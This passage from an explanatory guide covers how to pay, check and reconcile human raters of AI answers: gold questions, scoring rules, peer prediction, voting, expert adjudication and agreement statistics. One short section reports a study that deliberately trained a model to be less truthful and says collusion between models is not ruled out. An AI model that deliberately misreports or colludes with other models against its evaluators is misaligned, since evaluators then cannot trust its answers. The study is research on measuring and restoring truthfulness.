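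Some gold questions are obvious, such as an instruction to "select the first option". Liu's team compared such instructions with real gold questions in an experiment with 90 paid annotators. Each annotator had nine tasks, two of them gold, and earned a bonus for getting the gold ones right. Annotators who got all the real gold questions right did better on the other tasks than those who missed one. This gap was smaller with the instructions, so they were a worse way to identify careful annotators. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

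Raters can also identify gold questions by how often they repeat. If 200 raters all answer the same 20 gold questions, each one appears 200 times, while an ordinary item might appear three times. Raters who share what they have seen can soon list the gold questions. The manager can replace gold questions regularly, or avoid the problem by having an expert check ordinary items picked at random after the raters have finished.

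### Paying for stated confidence

Pay can also depend on how sure raters say they are. Wen and colleagues had students judge computer programs and paid the most for verdicts that were both confident and right. The table compares their schedule with a proper scoring rule that pays $9 minus $8 times the squared error, which the Brier score averages.

| Stated confidence | Wen's pay if right, if wrong | Average for a rater who is 60% sure | Squared-error pay if right, if wrong | Average for the same rater |
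|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9, $1 | $5.80 | $9.00, $1.00 | $5.80 |
| 75% | $4, $2 | $3.20 | $8.50, $4.50 | $6.90 |
| 50% | $2, $2 | $2.00 | $7.00, $7.00 | $7.00 |

Under Wen's schedule, a rater with more than a one in six chance of being right earns more on average by claiming certainty than by claiming 75 percent confidence. A rater choosing between two verdicts is always at least 50 percent sure of one of them, so claiming certainty always pays best. A rater who tossed a coin and claimed to be certain would average $5, compared with $2 for admitting to having no idea.

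Wen and colleagues chose this schedule to discourage answers of 50 percent. They acknowledge that it isn't a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. This calls for caution about their finding that evaluators became more confident in wrong verdicts after the model was trained. The schedule was the same before and after training, so it doesn't explain the increase, but the stated figures don't measure how sure people really were. For questions about passages, the researchers paid $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which rewards an honest verdict but gives evaluators no reason to report their confidence honestly.

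Under the squared-error rule, as with the Brier score, the rater in the table would do best to report exactly 60 percent if the form allowed it, for an average of $7.08. But the rule pays $7 to someone who never opens the program and always answers 50 percent. A careful rater who becomes 95 percent sure averages about $8.60, so her work earns her an extra $1.60. Under Wen's schedule the same work earns $3.60 more than a coin toss, which is a good reason to be reluctant to switch to the squared-error rule.

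Raising the stakes doesn't solve this if no payment can be negative, because a squared-error rule then gives at least three-quarters of the top payment to a person who answers 50 percent every time. The manager can subtract $7 from every payment without changing which report pays best. A rater who is certain then gains $2 if right and loses $6 if wrong, and an answer of 50 percent gains nothing. The manager can add up gains and losses over a batch of claims and pay the hourly wage separately. But if the total can't fall below zero, a rater who is far behind can't lose any more and may start to gamble.

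Prizes for the most accurate raters also reward exaggeration. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites research showing that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have an incentive to misreport their opinions. Suppose ten raters are all 60 percent sure of a claim and the best score on it wins a prize. If everyone reports 60 percent, they share the prize equally. If one rater reports 65 percent instead, that rater will win the whole prize 60 percent of the time. The survey also cites a finding that such contests can improve a group's combined forecast, because people put more weight on what only they know, but this is little help to a developer who wants to use each rater's confidence as stated.

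### Peer prediction

Scoring a rater's confidence requires a known answer. Experts can check a claim about antibiotics against medical sources, but they have no comparable way to settle whether a reply is considerate. For ratings like these, peer prediction schemes compare raters' judgments with one another and correct for the agreement expected by chance.

One such scheme, correlated agreement, gives a rater 1 point if she and a colleague agree on an item. It subtracts 1 point if her verdict on that item matches the colleague's verdict on a different item. The rater who thinks the mucus claim is false expects 20 percent of colleagues to fail it. If colleagues fail only 10 percent of claims in general, failing this one earns her 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 points on average, and passing it earns 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. Her honest verdict now scores higher, although most of her colleagues disagree with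 her. But if colleagues fail 30 percent of claims in general, the two scores swap and she does better by passing it.

#### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each rater for a verdict and for a prediction of how many others will give each verdict. The score for verdict k is:

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of raters who gave verdict k, and y_k is the geometric average of the shares that raters predicted for it. The sum runs over every possible verdict j, p_j is this rater's own prediction, and α sets how much predictions count. The first term rewards verdicts that are more common than raters predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

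Suppose 30 percent of raters fail the mucus claim, but everyone predicted that 20 percent would. A rater who fails it scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and one who passes it scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. With α at 1, everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority verdict scores higher because it was more common than raters predicted.

The idea depends on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think. A rater who believes the claim is false then expects that verdict to be more common than raters in general predict, and so expects to do best by reporting it. This assumes that raters start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have noticed. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that Prelec's guarantee also needs an infinite number of raters. Later versions work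 with small groups.

Even when the assumptions hold, the scheme elicits honest opinions, which may be wrong. If people predicted that 50 percent of raters would pass the claim and 60 percent do, passing it earns 0.18 and failing it earns −0.22. If the claim is a myth that more raters believe than people predicted, passing it would still pay more than failing it.

#### Bonuses and finer impressions

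Most peer prediction schemes guarantee only that honest raters get the best average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues show that this isn't enough to keep raters honest if the manager pays a bonus for scores above a cut-off. Some schemes give higher scores for matching another rater on a rare verdict, so a rater who needs an unusually high score may do better by always giving the rare verdict, which lowers their average score but raises their chance of a very high one.

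One remedy is to turn the score into the probability of winning a single fixed prize. Honest raters have the best chance of winning, but luck makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones. The researchers propose another remedy, enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many of a rater's verdicts will count as each type. If the fixed split is ten passes and ten fails and a rater passes 14 claims, the software flips four of those passes at random, so she gains nothing by giving the popular verdict more often. The guarantee holds only for ratings with two possible verdicts.

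Raters also notice more than a pass or fail can record. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports (2025)* models a rater's impression as a number and has each rater pass an answer only when that number is above some threshold. For each of several payment schemes, it works out when a threshold is stable. If a threshold isn't stable, raters have a reason to move it even if nobody sets out to lie.

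### The objection from cheap cues

Gao and colleagues raise the most serious objection to peer prediction. Students grading each other's essays can agree at a glance on an essay's length, neatness and number of grammatical errors, without reading it. Raters of AI answers could likewise agree on how confident an answer sounds without checking whether it is accurate.

Under correlated agreement, raters can still earn more by judging how confident a claim sounds than by checking it. Suppose 20 percent of claims are false and careful raters are right 90 percent of the time, independently of one another. Two of them agree on the same claim 82 percent of the time and on different claims about 62 percent of the time, so each earns the difference, about 0.20 points per claim. Now suppose half the claims sound confident, and all raters pass those and fail the rest. They always agree on the same claim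 and agree half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.50 points per claim for almost no work.

Gao's team proves that this problem affects every payment scheme that works without advance knowledge of how raters' impressions are related. Such a scheme can't distinguish reports of an answer's quality from reports of some other feature that all the raters noticed, so there are always situations in which reporting the other feature pays better. When judging quality takes effort, there are also situations in which every rater would be better off if they all stopped making that effort.

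#### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues favor a simpler method. A trusted evaluator reviews a random share of the work. Raters earn a bonus when they agree with the evaluator on a reviewed claim, and a flat payment for everything else. Suppose checking a claim carefully takes effort that a rater values at 50 cents and raises her chance of being right from 60 to 90 percent. With a $10 bonus, careful checking raises her expected bonus by $3 on each reviewed claim, so it is worth her effort if the evaluator reviews at least one claim in six. With a $5 bonus, the evaluator would have to review one in three. Bonuses average about $1.50 per claim either way, so larger, rarer bonuses save the evaluator's time without costing more. The theory ignores that real raters may dislike the extra uncertainty.

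Adding peer prediction to the spot checks can increase the number of checks needed. Suppose the scheme pays $1 for matching a colleague on each unchecked claim, and the whole group judges by tone. A rater who starts checking carefully matches the others only 58 percent of the time, assuming her mistakes are unrelated to tone. The spot checks must compensate her for both her effort and the lost matching payments, so the evaluator would have to check about 27 percent of claims instead of 17 percent. Gao and colleagues prove that every peer prediction scheme they knew of that fits their definition needs at least as many checks as spot checking alone.

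The result requires an evaluator whose verdicts are unbiased, though they may contain random errors. It also counts only the number of checks, not the rewards, because the researchers had grades and points in mind. They had used spot checks in a large class for three years and report that they worked well, which gives the method some support. In earlier experiments with peer prediction, participants reported truthfully in some studies but colluded on uninformative reports in another.

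#### Newer mechanisms

A cue that lets raters agree without doing the work does less damage if the developer can observe it too. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to raters who paste their tasks into a chatbot. The developer has an AI model answer the same questions, then scores raters by correlated agreement only among questions that got the same AI answer. Two raters who always copy the AI agree as often across different questions in such a group as on the same question, so they score zero.

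The same correction should work for tone. If the developer sorts claims into confident and hesitant ones and compares raters within each group, raters who judge by tone earn nothing. Careful raters still earn 0.20 if false claims are equally common in both groups. The correction only removes the reward for judging by cues that the developer measures.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective ratings and five kinds of AI model. After they accounted for another answer from the same model, human ratings were more closely related to one another than the AI answers were. That is enough to catch people who copy the AI or answer at random on some of their tasks, but not people who do the work and then mix in the AI's answer. The researchers also only simulated cheating. The method is more convincing for identifying raters whose work needs a closer look than for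 setting their pay.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction on AI models instead of people. One model's answer earns a score according to how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. If the second model gives the third model's answer a 40 percent probability before seeing the first model's answer and 80 percent afterwards, the score is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be less truthful, then used these scores to recover most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. They acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion, so this doesn't answer Gao's objection. Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes without colluding.

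### Whether accuracy pay reduces political bias

Schemes that pay for accuracy avoid these problems, but they help only if raters can judge more accurately when they try. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, 462 people judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate, and half of the participants could earn up to $1 for correct answers.

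People with the bonus got 11.01 headlines right, and people without it got 10.43. Partisan bias, meaning the tendency to believe headlines that suit one's own side more than those that suit the other, was 31 percent smaller with the bonus. Almost all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other side, which people accepted 52 percent of the time with the bonus and 38 percent without it. The bonus didn't make people significantly better at rejecting false headlines.

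In another experiment, some participants could earn money both for accuracy and for guessing which headlines their own party would like. They were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than participants paid only for accuracy. This is another reason to have different people judge whether users will like an answer and whether it is accurate, especially if both ratings affect pay.

*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In the first study, 1,344 Americans judged 20 statements based on little-known social science findings. The researchers had altered half of the statements to make them false. With 10 cents at stake on each statement, pay reduced partisan bias by 33.5 percent. In a second study with $1.50 at stake, it reduced bias by 21.6 percent, and participants lost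 an average of $7.20 because of the bias that remained.

These results are closer than the titles suggest, since paying for accuracy removed between a fifth and a third of the bias in both papers. Rathje's team emphasizes that reduction, while Stein's team emphasizes the remaining bias, which probably reflects sincere belief. In a third study, Stein and colleagues let people avoid any loss by rating a statement false. In one version, people gained 50 cents for accepting a true statement and lost $1.50 for accepting a false one, so accepting a statement made sense only if they were more than 75 percent sure it was true. Most of the bias remained, which suggests that people were confident in their mistakes.

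Raters who can look things up have an advantage over these participants, who mostly had to rely on what they already believed. Bonuses barely improved the accuracy of unaided raters in Jain's fact-checking study, so they are unlikely to make up for a lack of evidence or time.

Part of the improvement may also be strategic. Both teams consider that participants may have reported what they thought experts believed instead of their own beliefs. Raters who earn money on gold questions have the same incentive to learn the views of whoever wrote them. If the writers lean one way politically, raters will learn to lean that way too. People from both sides should review the gold questions on political topics.

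Incentives other than money can also encourage accuracy. Rathje and colleagues had one group read a short text about how much people value accuracy and promised them feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44 percent of the true headlines that suited the other side, compared with 35 percent with no encouragement and 49 percent with pay. A rating scheme could promise raters the same feedback on gold questions.

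### Judging the process or the result

Paying raters for correct verdicts can punish a careful rater for bad luck and reward a careless one for a good guess. A manager could instead judge how raters reach their verdicts, by checking whether they searched for contrary evidence and copied the passage that settled the claim.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments that compared judging people on their results with judging them on their process. The average difference was not significant (0.09 standard deviations in favor of judging results). Judging results worked better on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and judging the process worked better on simple ones, by 0.96. One of the complex tasks was a forecasting tournament that scored 422 participants on the accuracy of their predictions.

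The split between simple and complex tasks is weak evidence. Only three of the nine experiments involved simple tasks, and results varied widely within both groups. All nine took place in laboratories, mostly with students, and none involved rating AI answers. The paper reports 1,080 participants, but its figures for the separate experiments add up to 1,362, so at least one figure is probably wrong. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias (2025)* found that neither education nor accountability changed people's moral judgments. It cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the effect of holding raters accountable varied greatly, depending for instance on whether they answered to a superior or to the person they were rating.

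If the split holds for raters, looking up whether Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 is a simple task, and the manager can judge the work by whether the rater found and quoted a suitable source. Weighing conflicting studies is closer to forecasting, so results on gold questions should count for more there. Even for simple claims, the manager shouldn't pay by the number of sources or the length of the notes, since raters could earn more by padding them. A reviewer could instead open a few of the quoted pages each week and check that they support the verdict.

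## Settling disagreements between raters

Even careful, fairly paid raters disagree. For example, three out of five might pass the claim that green mucus during a cold means you need antibiotics, while the other two fail it. A developer who wants a single verdict should first find out why they disagree.

### Finding the cause

Raters can disagree because a case is debatable, though managers tend to blame careless work. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a study of people labelling parts of speech, in which most disagreements fell on cases that linguists debate. If the rating form asks for evidence and reasons, a manager can usually tell whether a disagreement comes from carelessness or from a debatable case.

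| Cause | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater changes the verdict on a second look, or often misses gold questions | Discard the verdict and have someone else check the item |
| Missing evidence | Raters cite different sources, or one cites none | Show everyone the sources and ask again |
| Unclear instruction | Raters cite the same passage but read a word such as "better" differently | Define the word and rerate the items it affects |
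| Difference in values | Raters accept the same facts and the same reading, but still differ | Keep all the scores |

It makes sense to work down the table, because a difference in values is hard to identify until the other causes are ruled out. Raters may also differ only because the form made them choose between two defensible scores. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate source of variation.

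Raters can help identify why they disagree. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to choose among six possible causes. In one of two tasks, workers judged whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Before discussing the cases, 49 percent expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24 percent still blamed it afterward. It is therefore better to ask raters about causes after they have seen one another's reasons.

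Groups were less likely to settle a case when more members blamed their disagreement on personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence. But members gave these causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

Unclear instructions are easier to fix before the main work starts. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked crowd workers to find images that the instructions didn't clearly cover. The person who commissioned the work decided how some of these should be labelled, and those decisions became examples in the instructions. Labelling accuracy improved.

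When raters disagree because their perspectives differ, a small group can discuss the difficult items on behalf of the rest. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), 40 people discussed such items, and the researchers used the sessions to write guidelines for other workers. The method adds context to ambiguous items and reserves discussion for real disagreements. It aims to reduce a group's uncertainty, which doesn't necessarily make the group right.

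### Majority vote

If five raters are each right 75 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, exactly three will be right 26 percent of the time, four 40 percent, and all five 24 percent. The majority is therefore right about 90 percent of the time.

The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were individually that accurate, but a majority vote with about 5.5 ratings per sentence reached only 80.6 percent accuracy. This suggests that the raters often made the same mistakes, perhaps because they shared a false belief or because some sentences were harder for everyone. These invented cases show how either could produce the observed result. In each, the average rater is right 75 percent of the time.

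| How often each rater is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every sentence | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% on half the sentences, 55% on the rest | 80% | 88% |
| 90% on three-quarters of the sentences, 30% on the rest | 78% | 75% |

In the scheme in the last row, most people believe a myth for about a quarter of the sentences. Adding raters makes the results slightly worse, because a larger group is more likely to vote for the myth.

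The rule for ties may explain a little of the gap. Jain and colleagues counted a tie as "inaccurate", which is wrong when the sentence is true. Six independent raters who are each right 75 percent of the time would tie on 13 percent of sentences. If three-quarters of the sentences were true, the rule would lower the majority's accuracy from 90 to 86 percent. The actual effect was probably smaller, because only sentences with an even number of ratings can tie.

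### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. For true-or-false claims, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate how common true claims are, how often each rater passes true claims, and how often each passes false ones.
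3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each claim is true, given who passed it and who failed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all claims are true, and the method estimates that Ana is right 90 percent of the time and Ben and Carl are each right 60 percent of the time. Ana fails a claim that Ben and Carl pass. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the claim is false and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is true. The claim is therefore 80 percent likely to be false, although the majority passed it.

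Keeping separate pass rates for true and false claims helps with raters who pass almost everything. If a rater passes 95 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, a pass is very weak evidence that a claim is true, but a fail doubles the odds that it is false.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If most raters believe certain medical myths and one rater looks them up, step 1 accepts the myths and step 2 marks her down for disagreeing. Repeating the steps can then lower her weight further. The method also treats a rater with unusual values as inaccurate.

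Adding gold questions and fixing their answers from the start reduces the problem, because the estimate of each rater's accuracy then rests partly on known answers. The estimates also need plenty of data. Jain and colleagues used at most 28 ratings per person. If eight of those were of false claims, the estimate for a rater who catches 75 percent of false claims would typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

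### Discussion between raters

Discussion makes raters agree more, but its effect on their accuracy seems to depend on what they share. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) tested what happens when people see only one another's votes. Groups of 20 answered factual questions, such as whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science and technology improve their lives. They then saw how the others had voted and answered again.

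The share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points in groups where most people started with the right answer and fell by 6.3 points in groups where most started with the wrong one. In one group, support for a wrong answer rose from 53 to 74 percent. People who were wrong changed their minds more often than people who were right (21 against 13 percent), but the majority had a stronger influence.

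When sharing votes only enlarges the majority, the group's verdict looks more reliable but is no more accurate, because it hasn't changed. Becker and colleagues advise groups that must decide by voting to vote independently.

Exchanging arguments has given better results. *Cicero* (2019) is a system in which crowd workers argue about a case in a live conversation. On a task of finding relations in text, it raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed workers general written justifications. This may be because a live reply can address the other person's specific mistake.

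Schaekermann and colleagues took several precautions against conformity. Their 316 workers labelled cases alone and highlighted their evidence, then joined text chats in groups of three with one dissenter. Everyone used an invented name and gave a final verdict privately, with "irresolvable" as an option. The researchers conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate. The two comparison groups that reconsidered cases without discussion had only 26 and 24 people, so it is unclear precisely how much the discussion added. Groups were also less likely to agree when members contributed equally, so some agreements may have come from one person doing most of the arguing.

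Scores given after a discussion shouldn't be used to measure reliability. *The Review Lottery* (2026) studied reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found more papers with identical scores from every reviewer than its statistical model predicted (23.7 against 19.2 percent in 2020). It attributes this to reviewers converging during discussion, which makes their scores overstate how well a different group would have agreed with them. The paper also cites a randomized trial that found no evidence that whoever opens a discussion has an outsized influence on the outcome.

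A sensible procedure would therefore record each rater's first verdict, have raters exchange source passages and reasons without seeing the vote count, and collect final verdicts privately. No study described here tested this exact combination.

### Expert adjudication

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared voting with discussion among experts. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed. Measured against the final grades, individual specialists caught between 74.4 and 82.1 percent of the cases that were moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1 percent, and discussion identified the 11.9 percent that the vote missed.

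Some disagreements arose because dust on the lens looked like disease or because specialists had overlooked tiny lesions. Others came from the instructions. When grading a related condition, some specialists had counted deposits within twice the standard distance from the center of the retina. The specialists discovered this during the discussion and regraded the affected images.

The study probably overstates the accuracy of both methods, because it used the panel's own consensus as the standard. If all three specialists missed a case, nobody discussed it, and the study counted the patient as healthy.

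A cheaper design has the same weakness. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded images without seeing each other's grades, and a senior specialist decided only the cases where they differed. If two raters are each right 75 percent of the time, independently, and the adjudicator is right 95 percent of the time, the raters will disagree on 37.5 percent of true-or-false claims and the final verdicts will be 92 percent accurate. That is slightly better than a vote among five such raters, but more than three-quarters of the mistakes will be on claims the adjudicator never saw. That share will be larger if the raters tend to make the same errors. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of the claims on which raters agreed.

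An adjudicator's judgments can also change over time. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person who set the reference labels for images of clouds and haze relabelled 232 of the images three months later and changed 54 percent of the exact labels. Among images that received a visibility grade both times, 89 percent stayed in the same category when the grades were reduced to good or poor. A developer can measure this inconsistency by mixing old cases into the adjudicator's work, and should report only distinctions that the adjudicator makes consistently.

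### Keeping the spread of scores

When raters differ over values, an adjudicator can only impose one person's values on the rest. A majority vote hides minority views. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can see questions about aging differently from crowd workers, who are mostly younger. If a tenth of the raters are older and all of them object to an answer that everyone else likes, a majority of a random panel of five will still approve it 99 percent of the time.

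Keeping every score avoids this and makes methods such as bridging possible. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes training a model to predict the whole distribution of ratings instead of a single label. It also recommends explicitly stating any limits on acceptable disagreement when designing the scheme. Without such limits, a manager could attribute disagreement caused by bad instructions to a difference in values.

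The spread shouldn't decide questions of fact, where it shows only how popular a myth is.

### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewing a whole work involves many judgments at once, so disagreement is harder to remove. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

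| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In the 2021 figures, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews count as agreement. Leaving them out raises the share of split decisions to 26.6 percent. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier, which may have skewed the results. Even so, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) uses both experiments to calibrate its simulations of conference review.

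Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the split papers what had happened and received comments on 99 of the 203. The chairs called the paper borderline in about 48 percent of responses, stood by their own committee in 45 percent, and thought the other committee was right in 7 percent. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Unclear instructions also seem to have contributed. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common.

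On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each agreed internally. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

For the duplicated papers, the 2021 chairs accepted any paper that one committee had recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws. Someone reviewing AI-written memos could adopt part of this rule by letting one documented error outweigh any number of reviewers who noticed nothing. If nobody can name an error, it is better to record a split decision as borderline than to use it in training as a confident pass or fail.

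### The adjudicator's record

An adjudicator's decision is much more useful if others can check it. On its form, NeurIPS asked chairs to explain how they had used the reviews and discussion, justify any decision that the reviews didn't clearly support, and note whether the decision could have gone the other way. The record below applies the same idea to the invented dispute about green mucus.

| Entry | What the adjudicator writes |
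|---|---|
| First verdicts | Three true, two false |
| Cause | Missing evidence, since the three who passed the claim named no source |
| Evidence | The exact words of the medical guidance, with its title and date |
| Decision | False, 95 percent sure |
| Reason | The guidance says that color alone doesn't show a need for antibiotics |
| Dissent | One rater still passes the claim, because a doctor once gave her antibiotics for green mucus |
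| Follow-up | Use the claim as a training example and leave the instructions unchanged |

The adjudicator should read the evidence and reasons before seeing the vote count, and should update every entry if the decision changes. At NeurIPS in 2021, nine papers seem to have been marked both "reject" and "can be bumped down", apparently because chairs changed the decision but not the note about how firm it was.

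The dissent belongs in the record even when the adjudicator is sure. Schaekermann and colleagues cite Solomon's argument that dissenting positions often rest on information that a consensus would lose. If the same objection appears in dozens of records, the manager should suspect the instructions or the source before blaming the raters.

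## Testing whether a rating scheme works

Managers often judge a rating scheme by how closely its raters agree. High agreement shows that a scheme is reliable, but its validity has to be tested separately. Reliability is also hard to measure, because the usual coefficients can give very different figures for the same ratings.

### Three coefficients for the same ratings

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 answers is correct.

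| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.90. But two people who mark nearly everything correct will often agree by luck. The usual coefficients all adjust for this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

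**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, at their usual rate. Both raters mark 90 percent of answers correct, so by chance they would both say "correct" 81 percent of the time and both say "incorrect" 1 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, observed agreement is 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

**Krippendorff's alpha** pools all raters' verdicts before estimating chance agreement and makes a small correction for sample size. Here it is 0.45. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. It is convenient for most rating projects because each rater sees only some of the answers.

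**Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters guess on only some of the answers. With two possible verdicts, its formula for chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers marked correct. Here p is 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.9 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

The gap between 0.44 and 0.88 comes entirely from the estimate of chance agreement. Kappa's estimate is 82 percent, which leaves only 18 points above chance, and the ten disagreements remove more than half of those. AC1's estimate is never above 50 percent when there are two verdicts. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) calls it a paradox that kappa can be low when raters agree on almost everything. The same pattern appears in real data in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote. Pairs of raters agreed on 88 to 100 percent of diagnoses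 of one personality disorder, yet for one pair kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757.

AC1 has a weakness too, because it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who never read the answers and each mark 90 percent of them correct at random would agree about 82 percent of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.78. But kappa is unstable when few answers are incorrect. If rater A had passed one of the five answers that both raters failed, kappa would have dropped from 0.44 to 0.36, while AC1 would have barely changed.

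For a scheme meant to catch errors, the most useful figure is the share of one rater's failed answers that the other rater also failed. Here each rater failed ten answers, and the other failed only five of those ten. A manager should report this share and the four counts along with any coefficient. Verbal labels add little. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, 0.44 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1 at all.

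### Perfect agreement on wrong verdicts

Suppose 30 of 100 answers are false. Two raters catch the same 10, miss the same 20, and pass all 70 true answers. All three agreement coefficients equal 1, although the raters missed two-thirds of the errors. Both may be checking only the claims that sound doubtful.

A third rater looks everything up and catches all 30. She agrees with each of the others on 80 answers, for a kappa of 0.41. Because her agreement is the lowest of the three, a manager who dropped raters on that basis would drop the only accurate one.

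Statistical corrections for rater differences don't solve this problem. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analyzed scores from 1 to 7 that 15 trained raters gave to article summaries. Its model explains each score by the summary's quality, how demanding the criterion is, how severe the rater is, and how the rater uses the scale. After this adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above all the other systems and the summaries written by people. Before it, a different system had the highest average score among the models.

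The adjustment is worthwhile when some raters are harsher than others, provided that raters overlap on enough items. But the study had no outside measure of quality, so it can't show that the new ranking is closer to the truth. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the adjustment can't remove an error that all the raters share.

### What agreement looks like in practice

Several recent studies measured how well raters agree on aspects of epistemic quality. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), five people judged 30 AI answers about contested historical events, such as atrocities that a government denies. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 100 AI replies to users who had disagreed with the AI. They labeled features such as whether the AI kept its claim and what support it offered.

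Two larger projects asked professionals to judge AI work. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations in which physicians decide whether an AI's answer meets written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, people from 44 occupations compared unlabeled documents, spreadsheets and other work by AI models and human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

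| What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in short texts (Hosking and colleagues) | Crowd workers | AC1 0.64 |
| Distortion of history (Ortu and colleagues) | Five people | AC1 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy of summaries (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish) | Trained raters | Weighted kappa 0.50 |
| Handling of user disagreement (Alnasser and colleagues) | Two experts | 77.5%, kappa 0.58 |
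| Endorsement of the user's account (Chi and colleagues) | Two clinically trained raters | Weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Endorsement of the user's account (Chi and colleagues) | Lay raters | 0.08 (intraclass correlation) |
| Medical answers (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Physicians | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases, macro-F1 0.57 to 0.73 |
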